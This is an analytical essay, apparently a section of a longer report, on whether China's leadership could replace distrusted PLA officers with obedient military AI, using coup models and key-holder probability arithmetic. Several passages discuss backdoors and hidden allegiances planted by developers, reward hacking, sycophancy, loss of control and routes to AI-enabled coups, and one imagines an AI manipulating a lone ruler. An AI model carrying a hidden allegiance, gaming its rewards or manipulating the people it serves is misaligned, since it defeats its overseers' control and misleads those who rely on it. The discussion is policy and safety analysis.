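# Why obedient military AI would not solve an authoritarian principal-agent problem

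## The Party's distrust of its officers and the proposal to rely on machines

Every ruler delegates the use of force to people who know more about their own units than he does and who may not want what he wants. Economists and political scientists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal, who delegates a task, must get the agent, who carries it out, to serve the principal's aims even when the agent's own aims differ and the principal cannot see everything the agent does. The problem is severe for authoritarian rulers because officers who can fight a foreign enemy can also arrest the government. Since 2025, a few analysts of China have suggested that its leaders may turn to artificial intelligence (AI) for a solution, because a machine has no career, relatives or faction. No state has replaced its officer corps with AI, but China is the natural case to study because Xi Jinping, who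 heads both the Communist Party and the armed forces, has removed most of his top commanders, and the Chinese military is rapidly experimenting with AI.

### The Party's army

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) answers to the Chinese Communist Party. Its highest command body, the Central Military Commission (CMC), formally exists as both a Party organ and a state organ. The political scientist Holly Snape explains in *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* that the Party's Central Committee forms the Party commission, and the national legislature votes the same people into the state commission four to six months later. Xi Jinping chairs both.

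The state constitution of 1982 gave the commission's chairman supreme power over military decisions, according to the South China Morning Post's *What is China's Central Military Commission and why is it so powerful?*, and in 2017 the Party wrote his overall responsibility for the commission's work into its own constitution. Chinese officials call this the chairman responsibility system, and it has gained detailed rules under Xi. Snape, drawing on a Chinese scholar's account of the commission's unpublished work rules, reports that the chairman must approve troop operations and the appointment or removal of senior officers, and must sign every document the commission issues. A vice-chairman needs his permission to leave Beijing to inspect troops.

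Earlier chairmen held the same title but had less control. The vice-chairmen had considerable autonomy under Hu Jintao and, to some degree, under Jiang Zemin. *The Yuan Stops Here* recounts that in late 2014 the military press began to contrast Xi's arrangement with the earlier "vice-chairman responsibility system". A commission circular of November 2017, which James Mulvenon quotes in the China Leadership Monitor, shows the tone of the campaign: the army should follow Xi's command, answer to his order and "never worry him".

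The chairman responsibility system is also meant to get reliable information to the top. Party organisations inside the military must ask for instructions before acting on important matters and then report back, and inspectors check that they have done so. Separate "information services" are supposed to supply the chairman with verified facts. Snape concedes that outsiders do not know whether any of this works as intended.

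For a long time, Xi let the PLA police itself, through its own discipline inspectors and through political commissars, the uniformed officers who carry out the Party's political work in the ranks. In *PLA Watch #17*, Phillip Saunders describes a tacit bargain, dating back to Deng Xiaoping, under which the Party gave the PLA a good deal of autonomy in military affairs in exchange for political loyalty. Saunders, who directs a centre for the study of the Chinese military at the US National Defense University, thinks the purges of 2026 may have ended the bargain.

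### The commission after January 2026

On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of two generals. Zhang Youxia was a vice-chairman of the commission, second only to Xi in the chain of command, and outsiders had long regarded him as Xi's closest military ally. Liu Zhenli ran the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. An editorial in the commission's newspaper, the PLA Daily, accused both men of "seriously trampling on and undermining" the chairman's system of responsibility (China Daily, 2026). They lost their seats on the state commission in late August. On 21 September the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body between plenums, approved the reports on their cases, and both men were expelled from the Party and the military the same day. Xinhua's short official notice, *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), mentions only violations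 of discipline and law. The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) gives the longer charges, which include forming cliques and being "disloyal and dishonest to the party".

Xi named a seven-man commission in 2022. By October 2025 it had lost three members: the defence minister Li Shangfu, whom Xi removed in 2023; the vice-chairman He Weidong; and the head of political work Miao Hua. With Zhang and Liu also out, only Xi and Zhang Shengmin remain. Zhang Shengmin, who replaced He as vice-chairman in October 2025, made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. A plenum of the Central Committee raised him to the Politburo on 29 October 2026, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026), but ABC Color's *China eleva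 al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026) noted that the closing communiqué named nobody to the commission's empty seats. The commission still had only two members in early December, according to 聯合新聞網's *共軍反腐持續…軍委5人落馬剩習近平、張升民 選人用人要求對黨忠誠*, a Taiwanese news report.

The gaps extend further down. By one estimate, officers with permanent appointments held barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts in the summer of 2026, and interim appointees held nearly half. Xi has begun to fill the gaps. In July he promoted two officers to full general and put one of them, Zhang Shuguang, in charge of the military's anti-corruption body, according to AsiaOne's *China's Xi taps new military anti-graft chief, promotes 2 generals* (2026). By August new generals had taken over key commands, although acting or unconfirmed officers still appeared to hold many other senior posts, observers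 told CNA in *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026).

RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, judged that the command system endures, with deputies and second-line officers running it until the Party congress of 2027, and expected this to provide short-term stability. Snape adds that the commission mattered less in January 2026 than its formal rank suggests, because Xi's reforms had already shortened the chain of command from the chairman to the regional theatre commands and moved much of the expertise needed for fighting down to them.

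Outsiders do not know why the two men were purged. The Jamestown Foundation's *More Information Links Zhang Youxia's Purge to 2027 Preparations* interprets later PLA Daily articles as evidence of a dispute with Xi over how to develop the military. Saunders cannot tell how far Xi acted on concerns about corruption, loyalty, responsiveness to orders or military capability. The uncertainty matters because a machine that would help with one of these problems might do nothing for another.

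### One officer and what his leader cannot see

Suppose a brigade commander on the coast opposite Taiwan knows that thirty of his hundred amphibious vehicles will not start, but Xi has a report rating the brigade's readiness as excellent.

The state of the vehicles is hidden information, a fact that the agent knows and the principal does not. How the commander spent the past year is hidden action. He may have trained his crews at sea in bad weather, or had them rehearse one exercise until it looked good for the inspectors, and the report could be the same either way. His motives are a hidden aim. He may want to win a war for the Party, to reach retirement with his savings intact, or to see a disgraced patron return to power. These three problems call for different remedies. Inspectors who arrive unannounced will be able to count the dead engines, but they will not learn whether the commander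 would obey an order to fire on a crowd, or which side he would take if two Party leaders gave him opposite orders.

A commander who cares only about avoiding punishment will lie about his brigade's readiness if he expects a smaller penalty for lying than for admitting that it is not ready. If he suffers a penalty *H* for admitting it and a penalty *L* for being caught in a lie, which happens with probability *q*, he tells the truth when *H* is less than *q* times *L*. If inspectors catch one false report in ten, *L* must be more than ten times *H* for him to tell the truth. A purge that punishes both liars and commanders of weak units raises both penalties, and may leave him just as inclined to lie.

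The Chinese leadership already has this worry. In its disciplinary rules of late 2025, the commission warned against "false war-preparedness" and fabricated training results. In a speech that a Party journal published in October 2026, Xi complained that some directives are implemented wrongly or not at all. The plenum of that month called for removing people who comply in public and defy in private, and the commission's new promotion rules call for officers who are loyal to the Party and the same on the inside as they appear on the outside. This language describes the problem of hidden aims well, but requiring sincerity does not provide a way to measure it.

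The usual answer is to appoint monitors, but monitors are also agents whose loyalty is uncertain. Miao Hua kept the political files on senior officers and recommended them for promotion, which made him one of the main people Xi relied on to judge loyalty, until he was purged himself. Saunders considers four things Xi might now try, none of which relies on machines. Xi could promote younger generals with thinner networks, although the candidates would still be somewhat corrupt. He could tighten the political and disciplinary apparatus, as he did in 2016 without success. He could rotate and purge senior officers so often that none of them settles in, but then commanders would never learn their jobs and might conclude that removing Xi is the safer course. Or he could set the civilian security services to watch the army. Saunders doubts that any of these would work and suspects that the problem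 has no solution.

### The substitution thesis

Under the substitution thesis, a leadership that distrusts its officers may use AI in their place. The attractions of doing so correspond fairly closely to what a commander can hide. A sensor on an engine reports a fault regardless of how the news affects anyone's promotion. Software can record every order it receives and every step it takes, so an auditor can reconstruct events that a commander would rather not disclose. It has no patron and gains nothing from a bribe. Before the army fields a program, engineers can run copies of it through thousands of simulated crises, including a faked coup, which nobody can do with a general. If the leader dislikes the results, he can withdraw the program without leaving resentful protégés behind.

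The analysts who have raised the idea put it much more cautiously. In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2025), Meia Nouwens, who works on Chinese security at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, writes that if corruption continues to plague the PLA's high ranks, its leadership could seek AI-enabled command and control to overcome potential disloyalty. She expects such systems to be a long way off and lists obstacles including political risk, bias, unreliability and a shortage of talent and trustworthy data.

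The second statement comes from Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026), Georgetown University researchers who had read thousands of PLA procurement requests. In *China's AI Arsenal*, an article for Foreign Affairs, they warn that the PLA "may be tempted" to use AI decision-support systems as alternatives to a weak and inexperienced officer corps. They argue that relying too much on computer-generated analysis could lead commanders to misread an adversary's signals and make unsound decisions.

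Neither Nouwens nor the Georgetown group says that substitution has happened, and their concerns differ. Nouwens is concerned with disloyalty. Bresnick and his colleagues also say that China's leaders distrust the chain of command, but they expect AI to make up mostly for limited battlefield experience. These problems are easy to confuse, but they differ greatly. A leader who thinks his generals inexperienced wants them to have better advice, but one who thinks them disloyal has little to gain from that, since a good planning tool would also make a disloyal general more capable.

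In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Jaehwan Lim (2026), a professor of international relations in Tokyo, treats the purges and the investment in AI as two expressions of one problem: Xi's control over an army whose competence he does not fully trust. Lim suggests that Xi may be betting on AI to repair the damage. That is an inference from timing and from what the PLA is buying, and Lim finds almost no support in the PLA's newspaper for replacing commanders with AI.

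### Advising, acting within bounds, commanding

How much the thesis claims depends on how much of the officer's work the machine takes over.

In the more modest version of the proposal, AI advises and a human formally decides. A decision-support system sorts reports and sensor data, proposes three ways to move a brigade, and perhaps ranks them. Bresnick and his colleagues describe this arrangement. It leaves the commander with the thirty dead vehicles in his post, and he may even have supplied the readiness figures that the software uses.

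A larger step is AI that acts within bounds set by a commander. An officer gives a group of drones an area, a time window and a class of target, and the drones search and strike without asking again. Military writers often describe the human here as "on the loop", able to watch and call the drones back, rather than "in the loop", approving each action. The state needs fewer people to pull triggers, but it still needs an officer to set the bounds, and he can deliberately set them wrong.

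AI would replace officers only if it chose objectives, committed reserves and issued orders itself, whether to soldiers or to other machines. Nouwens reports that PLA researchers speak of an eventual "command brain", which suggests such a system, but the term leaves open who would approve its orders. The procurement records contain much evidence of better planning software and better drone swarms, but this is not yet evidence that anyone is replacing commanders.

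The boundaries are less clear in practice than in doctrine. A tired staff officer who always accepts the top-ranked option has handed the decision to the system, even though it is still formally his. Every stage also involves the engineers who train the system, the technicians who update it and whoever holds the access codes. A leader who replaces a general with a system has delegated to these people, and he may know less about them than he knew about the general.

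Some doubt that more software would loosen the bottleneck. Kareem Korayem, in Small Wars Journal's *Why Xi's Search for Loyalty is Strangling the PLA's Effectiveness* (2026), points out that command networks that show Beijing what a junior officer sees give him another reason to wait for orders. In such a culture, AI agents may speed up the flow of information but leave him as unwilling to act on it as before. This objection to AI that advises has less force against AI that acts or commands, because the timid officer no longer has to act. A defender of the substitution thesis would say that the purpose of using such AI is to stop depending on him.

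### Obedience, loyalty and alignment

In everyday use, "loyal" covers several properties, and a machine can have one without the others. Obedience means following instructions from whoever is able to give them. Loyalty means continuing to serve a particular principal when someone else offers orders or rewards. Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its principal wants, including in situations nobody foresaw.

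A military AI can obey every order without being aligned with the leader's wishes or loyal to the leader. For example, a battery of armed drones guarding a harbour might carry out any order that arrives with a valid code. If the leader ordered it to stop every vessel leaving port, it might sink a ferry full of Party officials fleeing a fire, which the leader would not have wanted. If a rebellious deputy then got hold of the codes and ordered it to fire on the leader's convoy, it would obey the deputy as readily as it had obeyed the leader.

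A decent human officer might have failed the test of obedience in the morning by letting the ferry pass and asking for instructions, and served the leader better as a result. This is awkward for a leader who sees questions from subordinates as the beginning of disloyalty.

Careful drafting might have saved the ferry if the battery ran on rules that engineers had written by hand and could read through. But most of the AI that militaries now want is made up of learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data or rewards. Engineers choose the data and rewards, then see what behaviour results. This approach creates several difficulties.

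A learned system is opaque when its users and builders cannot tell from inspection why it acts as it does or what it will do next. Its internal workings consist of a great many numbers. A leader who could not tell what his general was thinking may find that he can inspect every one of these numbers and still not understand the machine much better.

Specification gaming means satisfying a goal or score as written while defeating its purpose. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score is a reward used in training. A system rewarded for raising a brigade's readiness score might learn to schedule inspections on days when the broken vehicles are away for repair. The commander did much the same because he feared for his career, but a system can learn to do this without fear.

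Brittleness is a sharp drop in performance when conditions differ from those in training. A program that recognises ships in clear peacetime images may fail when faced with smoke, decoys or damaged hulls. This is a particular concern for the PLA, which has little combat experience and, as Bresnick and colleagues note, lacks many of the data sets that military AI requires.

Loss of control occurs when a system acts outside its authorised scope and its operators do not notice or cannot promptly stop it. This does not require a wish to rebel. An example would be drones that pursue a target across a border after their radio link fails.

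Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they appear to want to hear, which is also a familiar fault in staff officers. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone builds into a model and that appears only in response to a chosen trigger. It might let someone other than the leader give the model orders. For a ruler afraid of plots, it is perhaps the closest machine equivalent to an officer's secret allegiance, although the allegiance is held by the person who planted it.

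How serious these difficulties would be in an army is an empirical question, but no force of machines exists to compare with a force of officers. The available evidence is indirect and of very different kinds. Political scientists have models of when soldiers turn on rulers, and one can ask what changes in them if some of the soldiers are machines. Mathematical work on instructing machines produces results that hold wherever its assumptions do, but it cannot show that those assumptions hold for the PLA. In laboratory tests, experimenters have found particular models disobeying, or obeying too well, under conditions they chose. War games give models a role similar to a staff officer's, but only in simulated wars. Failures outside the laboratory have real consequences, but the records are messy and most involve civilian systems or other countries' armies. Chinese military articles and procurement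 notices show what the institution is willing to print and pay for, which is not the same as what Xi intends. Studies of AI built under censorship come closest to the political setting, but so far they mostly concern chatbots and surveillance rather than military command.

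## Models of military disloyalty, applied to machines

Unlike most agents, who can only cheat their principal, a general can replace him. Political scientists call the resulting problem the guardianship dilemma: an army strong enough to protect a ruler can also overthrow him, and an army too weak to overthrow him may lose to his other enemies. Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, previews a model of dictators and their right-hand men that changes ordinary agency theory in one way, by letting the agent try to become the principal.

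Rulers usually respond with coup-proofing, which means making a coup harder to organise. They scatter units, make commanders communicate only through headquarters, or keep a separate armed force to watch the army. These measures can also make it harder for the army to fight a war.

### A general who inherits the enemy

In 2015 R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev pointed out in the American Political Science Review that a general who seizes power must still fight the country's enemies. So a grave threat, which forces a ruler to build a strong army, can also keep that army loyal.

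Their model works as follows. The general's force has strength *S*, the ruler's own guard has strength 1, and the enemy has strength *T*. Each side wins a fight in proportion to its strength, so a coup succeeds with probability *S*/(*S* + 1), and the general defeats the enemy with probability *S*/(*S* + *T*). Ruling is worth 1 to him, his place in the existing order is worth *b*, and attempting a coup costs him *c*. He rebels if

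[*S*/(*S* + *T*)] × [*S*/(*S* + 1)] − *c* > [*S*/(*S* + *T*)] × *b*

McMahon and Slantchev draw their graphs with *b* at 0.25 and *c* at 0.30. With those values, a general with a force of strength 4 who faces an enemy of strength 3 gets about 0.16 from rebelling and 0.14 from staying loyal, so he rebels. If the enemy's strength rises to 4, he gets 0.10 from rebelling and 0.125 from staying loyal, so he stays loyal.

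In this model, a ruler who knows the size of the threat can avoid coups altogether by giving the general no larger an army than is safe, although that army may be too weak to win. A coup can happen when only the general knows how large the threat is. A ruler who believes the threat is large hands over a large army, and if the threat is in fact small, the general turns the army on him. This suggests a modest use for AI that doesn't replace anyone. Sensors and software could give the ruler his own estimate of the enemy, but they would help only if the estimate did not come from the officers he was trying to check.

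### An army that stays in its barracks

In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine (2022) describes two ways an army can be disloyal. It can stage a coup, or it can let the ruler fall by declining to defend him against an uprising. He argues that dictators fear competent armies less because they might stage a coup than because they often survive a change of regime intact, which gives their officers little reason to risk their lives for the ruler. These officers reliably fight for him only when the rebels are radicals who threaten the whole elite, including the officers themselves.

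Paine works out the army's choice in *Supporting Information for “Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma”*. In simplified notation, the army values the current ruler's survival at *R* and life under a new regime at *N*. If it fights, it saves him with probability *p*. If it fights and loses, it keeps only a fraction *g* of *N*. It prefers fighting to standing aside when

*pR* + (1 − *p*)*gN* > *N*

If *p* is 0.8 and *g* is 0.4, the army will fight for the ruler only if it values him at least 1.15 times as much as the new regime. An army that expects nothing from a new regime (*N* = 0) will fight for any ruler it values at all, unless it prefers a coup.

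Some dictators therefore build an army that would lose its position if they lost power. *Crafting the Dictator's Military*, Paine's earlier version of the model, contrasts these personally loyal forces with professional ones, which are better at repression. The ruler has to trade off an army's ability to save him against its willingness to do so.

### What an agent without ambition leaves out

A simpler inequality contains most of what matters for machines. An agent rebels if

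*pV* − (1 − *p*)*C* > *w*

Here *p* is the chance that the rebellion succeeds, *V* is the value of the prize, *C* is the punishment for failing, and *w* is the reward for staying loyal. An officer for whom *V* is 100, *C* is 50 and *w* is 20 rebels once his chance of success exceeds 70/150, or about 47%.

Purges change this calculation. If the officer thinks the Party has a one in five chance of arresting him whatever he does, staying loyal is worth four-fifths of 20 minus one-fifth of 50, which is 6. He now needs only a 37% chance of success. If a plan to replace him with software makes him expect to lose his post and get nothing for his loyalty, *w* falls to zero and the threshold falls to 33%. A ruler who sets out to replace his officers must therefore get through a period in which they are still armed and know they are being replaced.

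If we replace the officer with a machine and assume it has no aims of its own, every term in the condition for rebellion that depends on the officer's interests drops out. The machine gains nothing from taking power, so *V* is zero. It does not fear prison, so *C* is zero, and nobody has to buy its loyalty, so *w* is zero. The condition becomes 0 > 0, which is false whatever the chance of success. Paine's *N* is also zero, because a drone has no career to continue under the next government.

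In Paine's model, a ruler cannot get a highly competent army that has nothing to gain from his fall. Good enough machines could give him one, which is the strongest case for them in the theory of military loyalty.

### No pay, no faction, no refusal

People mostly make this case as a warning. In a 2016 post on the blog Duck of Minerva, the international relations scholar Heather Roff discussed the use of autonomous weapons at home, rather than the usual topic of their use in war. She starts from the theory, developed by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that leaders survive by keeping a winning coalition of supporters satisfied. The people who carry out a dictator's violence normally belong to that coalition, or at least have to be paid, whereas autonomous weapons need no pay. Roff argues that a leader could cheaply intimidate the supporters he used to reward if these weapons were linked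 to systems that track people's movements and online activity.

Roff considers the objection that every regime needs institutions, and institutions consist of people who want something in return. She agrees that this was true in the past, but replies that the past may be a poor guide because all past oppression relied on people to carry it out. She also concedes that people might eventually rise up, depending on the regime's money, foreign aid and technology. She presents her argument as hypothetical and offers no case of a ruler who has replaced human enforcers with machines.

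Soldiers have sometimes let down rulers and would-be rulers. Human Rights Watch (2012) gives the example of the plotters who tried to restore communist rule in the Soviet Union and failed because troops would not fire on a crowd. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military affairs, concludes that autonomous weapons are attractive to authoritarian regimes because they will not disobey orders or give in to humanitarian feeling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the extreme case, a dictator who no longer needs a coalition because drones and robots suppress uprisings for him.

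*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research group Forethought, gives the most detailed version. It assumes that AI outperforms the best human experts and that robots can fully replace soldiers. Under those conditions, it argues, a head of state could build an armed force that answers to him alone, and people's reluctance to carry out illegal orders would no longer restrain him. It also argues that competition between militaries could rush such systems into service with weak safeguards.

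In the Soviet example, though, the men who needed the troops to fire in August 1991 were trying to take power from the sitting president. Soldiers who refuse orders protect a ruler when a rival gives the orders, even though they are a danger to him when he wants to crush a protest. If he makes his forces unable to refuse, they will also obey anyone else who gains control of them.

### The people who control the machine

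A machine that obeys whoever holds its controls does not solve the ruler's loyalty problem, because the people around it can still be disloyal. Unlike the machine, a technician can want the prize, fear the punishment and weigh the reward. For him, only *p*, the chance of success, changes. If he has the same values as the officer, he rebels when *p* is above 47%. Alone with a pistol, he might have a 1% chance of taking over the government. If he can send new instructions to the drones that guard the leadership's compound, his chance might be 60%.

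Disloyalty can enter at several points. An operator with valid codes can give an order that the ruler never approved. A programmer can change which orders the system accepts or plant a backdoor, which researchers have already done in laboratory experiments. A supplier can deliver a system that works in demonstrations but fails in the field, a familiar danger in countries whose arms industries have a record of corruption. A rival leader who lacks these skills may be able to persuade or frighten someone who has them.

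Forethought describes four routes to a coup with an automated force, each traceable to a person. A leader may have insisted that the systems put his orders above the law, a developer may have built a hidden allegiance into them, a hacker may seize them, or someone with far better AI than everyone else may build a private force without the state noticing. The report sees the greatest risk of hidden allegiance in the leaders of AI companies, who could use one generation of systems to build the same allegiance into the next, long before any army ran its own tests. This scenario is speculative, and Forethought acknowledges that in 2025 such deception was basic and easy to discover. But a buyer inherits whatever the builder put into a system, even when the AI is not advanced.

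By Paine's reasoning, technicians are a particular worry. He argues that a competent army is unreliable because it expects to be useful to the next regime, and few people are more useful to a new regime than those who can keep its weapons working. An engineer who maintains the targeting software can expect a job offer from the new regime, even if a brigade commander widely known to be loyal to the dictator may not get one.

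A ruler could try to have the machine recognise him personally, so that stolen codes would not be enough to command it. This would be closer to loyalty than to mere obedience. But someone has to build the recognition system, store the record it uses to identify him, and replace both when they break.

### Ten commanders or two key-holders

Automation also changes how many people have to agree to a coup. Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, and each is willing to join with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are willing is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. If the same coup needs only two people who hold the keys to an automated force, the chance that both are willing is 0.3^2, or 9 in 100. That is about 15,000 times higher, even though each person is no more willing to join than before.

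*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how AI companies use their systems internally, makes the same point without the arithmetic, that coups used to require many human conspirators but a small group with highly advanced AI might not need them. McMahon and Slantchev also suggest, though they do not model it, that beyond some size an army may become too complex for any general to organise for a coup. This might help explain why the armies of the Soviet Union, North Korea and China stayed out of power. If so, automating the army would remove a protection that the Party already has.

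The figure of 6 in a million depends heavily on the assumption that commanders decide independently, which is unrealistic. They share grievances, read the same rumours and watch one another, and each is more willing to join if he thinks the others will. If there is a one in ten chance of a crisis in which each commander becomes willing with probability 0.9, and the probability is otherwise about 0.23, the average is still 0.3. But the chance that all ten are willing is now about 3.5 in 100, nearly all of it from the crisis, and the chance that both key-holders are willing rises to 13 in 100. The smaller group is still more dangerous, but only by a factor of about four.

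The example also assumes that the plotters need all ten commanders. Forethought notes that a few battalions were enough for some past coups, provided they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. If any three of the ten commanders would be enough, the chance that at least three are willing is about 62%, again assuming independence. The willing commanders must then find each other before the security services find them, and that difficulty protects the ruler. Finding each other is much easier for two key-holders who share an office.

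A ruler can respond by splitting the keys among more people. In the table, each holder is assumed, independently of the others, to have a 0.3 probability of being willing to plot and a 0.9 probability of being present and cooperative on a normal day.

| Keys needed to issue an order | Chance that enough holders would join a coup | Chance that a proper order goes through |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two | 9% | 81% |
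| All five of five | 0.2% | 59% |
| Any three of five | 16% | 99% |

Requiring all five keys makes a coup rare but blocks 40% of proper orders, which is hard to accept in a war over Taiwan that may begin with missile strikes on headquarters. Requiring any three of the five solves that problem but makes a coup more likely than with two holders. The ruler can insist that his own key always be one of those required. Nobody can then use the force without his key, but someone could capture him to get it, or disable the army by killing him.

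Another old remedy is to maintain rival forces. A ruler could have two separate drone fleets guard the capital, with different suppliers and two key-holders each. Plotters who want both fleets would need four people, and the chance that all four are willing is 0.8%. But the chance that at least one fleet has two willing key-holders is 17%, almost double the figure for a single fleet. The arrangement therefore makes a takeover without a fight less likely but a battle between the ruler's own machines more likely. The fleets may also not work well together against a foreign enemy.

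Forethought recommends measures of this kind, including using several independent suppliers and requiring more than one senior official to approve orders, possibly with a judicial veto. Its recommendations are meant for democracies. In China, they would conflict with the chairman responsibility system, which is meant to ensure that nobody can block Xi.

### Whose order counts

The keys that authorize orders must be assigned to someone, and a succession struggle is a dispute over who that should be. An automated force that accepts orders only from Xi personally would have no commander if he had an incapacitating stroke. If it accepts orders from whoever chairs the Central Military Commission, rivals would fight for control of the database that records who the chairman is. If it defers to the Party's Central Committee, each side would have a reason to produce a resolution in the committee's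 name.

The question would not be easy to answer under China's institutions. The Party commission's membership changes some months before the state commission's, so the two official lists can differ for a time. If Xi became unable to act while the commission had only two members, the only one left would be Zhang Shengmin, the discipline inspector.

In a constitutional crisis, human officers stall. They telephone one another, lose orders and wait to see who is winning. This can be cowardly, but it also gives politicians time to reach a settlement before anyone shoots. An automated force needs a rule in advance for whose orders to follow. Forethought considers what an AI system should do when the authorities disagree about what is legal, but has no firm answer. In one of its scenarios, the makers of military robots trained them to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding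 which comes first.

Someone could train the system to judge for itself and refuse an improper claimant. But as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* argues, armies want machines that extend their will and would reject weapons that refuse orders. A ruler who buys machines because officers can disobey him is unlikely to want one that decides when he is no longer the ruler. He also can't safely name his successor in the code, since that would give the successor a reason to take power early and reveal the successor's identity to the engineers.

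### Selection, monitoring, reward, punishment and rotation

Rulers manage officers with a fairly small set of tools, and not all of them work on machines.

Selection for loyalty works on machines, in some ways better than on people, because engineers can test copies in advance. But a system with a hidden allegiance could pass every test that does not contain its trigger, and the ruler depends on experts to choose the tests. Forethought worries that a dominant developer might be the only organisation with the skill to vet its own product.

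Monitoring improves most, but a machine's log of its orders helps only if whoever keeps it is honest and somebody can interpret it quickly. Even a perfect log is of little use to a ruler if nobody reads it until after a forty-minute coup has ended.

A ruler cannot use rewards and punishments to keep a machine loyal, as he might with an officer. The rewards used in training shape the machine's behaviour before it enters service. Foreign powers cannot bribe it, which is a real gain for the ruler, but he cannot deter it by threatening to delete it either. Both tools still work on the people who run the machine, and the ruler will probably have to be generous to them. In *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, Meng and Paine trace the durability of regimes founded in rebellion, such as the People's Republic of China, to power-sharing between the leader and military commanders he had fought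 alongside. Their shared history made their promises to each other believable. A leader has no such history with the software contractors who might replace his commanders.

Rotating an officer breaks up his local network, but moving a program from one province to another has no such effect, because every copy is the same wherever it runs. A ruler can instead change the codes, the operators and the supplier. If he does so often, nobody stays long enough to learn the job, a problem Phillip Saunders also saw in rotating generals.

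So the tools that still work on motives work on people, who are fewer than before but have more power each.

### A single person to persuade

The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, thinks dictators should fear the AI itself. He observes that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, while subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. He advises autocrats, "Don't rush to embrace AI," because a dictator who brings in a very capable AI gains a subordinate more powerful than himself.

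In SpotMedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari argues that an AI that learned to manipulate the US president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press and large companies, but that in a highly centralised system it would have to manipulate only one paranoid individual.

Harari supports this with analogies to courtiers and eunuchs. He does not show that an AI has ever captured a ruler, and the full claim requires an AI that pursues power. A weaker version does not. If one person decides everything, whoever shapes what he sees has great influence, and that could be the engineer who adjusts the system that summarises his reports. The chairman responsibility system already routes supposedly verified facts to one man. If an AI summarised them, a plotter could mislead him by tampering with that one system, and an honest error in it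 could go uncorrected.

However, a divided government can be slow to notice manipulation and slower to agree on a response, while a suspicious autocrat can have a system shut down within hours. His suspicion also makes him hard to flatter, though perhaps easy to deceive with a false report of treason. Harari accepts that AI may help dictatorships by letting the centre process more information than Soviet officials could. Lone rulers tend to dislike independent sources of advice, and his argument is best taken as a reason why they need them.

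### Better than officers is enough

A defender of the substitution thesis can reply that this standard is too high. Officers lie, take bribes and plot, so Xi needs only a machine that is more reliable than the men he has been arresting.

This is the right standard, and moving the loyalty problem to a few controllers does not by itself defeat the thesis. In the best argument for it, a reader commenting on Roff's post says that riot-control robots would need fewer human operators than a riot police force needs officers. The operators could work unarmed in a handful of buildings, where computers would record everything they did and a few armed loyalists would watch them. A ruler can investigate, pay and guard twenty people much better than twenty thousand.

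The key-holder example shows how much that watching would have to achieve. If the ten commanders are independent, two key-holders match their 6 in a million only if each is willing with a probability of about 1 in 400, down from 3 in 10. That is a lot to ask of any vetting system, especially after the man who kept the PLA's political files turned out to need vetting himself. If a crisis can sway all the commanders at once, as in the more realistic version, each key-holder's probability only has to fall to about 19 in 100, provided that the two decide independently. Substitution is therefore most attractive to a ruler who already thinks his officers would act together.

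But the risk of many brigades failing at once also matters to him. If the commanders of a hundred brigades each have an independent 5% chance of failing him in a crisis, he should expect to lose five brigades, and the chance of losing half of them is practically nil. If a hundred automated brigades run the same software, with a 1% chance of a flaw that disables or diverts them all, his average loss falls to one brigade, but he has a 1% chance of losing all hundred. Forethought describes the same danger when one developer's AI designs most of a country's military systems and reuses the same components, so that a few vulnerabilities expose most of those systems to attack.

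Using different software in different brigades would reduce this risk, but it would cost more money and make coordination harder. Whether machines are more reliable than soldiers also depends on the task. A sensor that counts working engines is probably more accurate than a frightened commander's report, and if it fails, the ruler is no worse informed than before. A machine may well be more dependable than a conscript for firing on a crowd. When two leaders both claim to command the army, "more reliable" has no clear meaning unless we specify which leader the machine is reliable for.

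### Numbers that nobody has

Nobody knows the probability that a Chinese general would join a coup, so the figure of 0.3 is only an illustration, as are the values of *V*, *C* and *w*. A leader who could measure these quantities would have no principal-agent problem. The arithmetic shows the direction of a change's effect and how much an assumption matters, but it cannot give the odds of a coup in Beijing.

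Such models are hard to test even with human armies. McMahon and Slantchev explain that published military budgets combine spending on salaries and pensions, which makes officers more content, with spending on equipment and training, which makes them more dangerous. They stress that their model is not a general account of coups and leaves out how plotters organise one. Paine compares types of human army but does not model a mixed force of officers, contractors and drones.

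The models also assume that officers calculate whether loyalty benefits them. Some officers obey out of belief, habit or professional pride, and would not rebel whatever they were offered. If the PLA has many of them, replacing them with machines and a few highly paid technicians would remove a source of loyalty that the inequality leaves out. The ruler in these models is one person who knows what he wants, whereas the Party has factions and an ageing leader.

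The most consequential assumption, however, was the concession that the machine's *V* is zero and that it does what its controller tells it. If a controller cannot state precisely enough what he wants, or if training produces something other than what he asked for, the ruler can lose control of his army even if every key-holder is perfectly faithful.

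## Formal results on giving instructions to a machine

Even if every key-holder is faithful and the machine has no ambitions, the ruler still has to tell it what to do. Engineers usually specify a learned system's goal with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action the system might take in each situation. Training then adjusts the system until its behaviour earns high numbers. If the function omits something the ruler cares about, the system will pursue a different objective from the ruler's. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that economists, lawyers and political scientists would call this a principal-agent problem.

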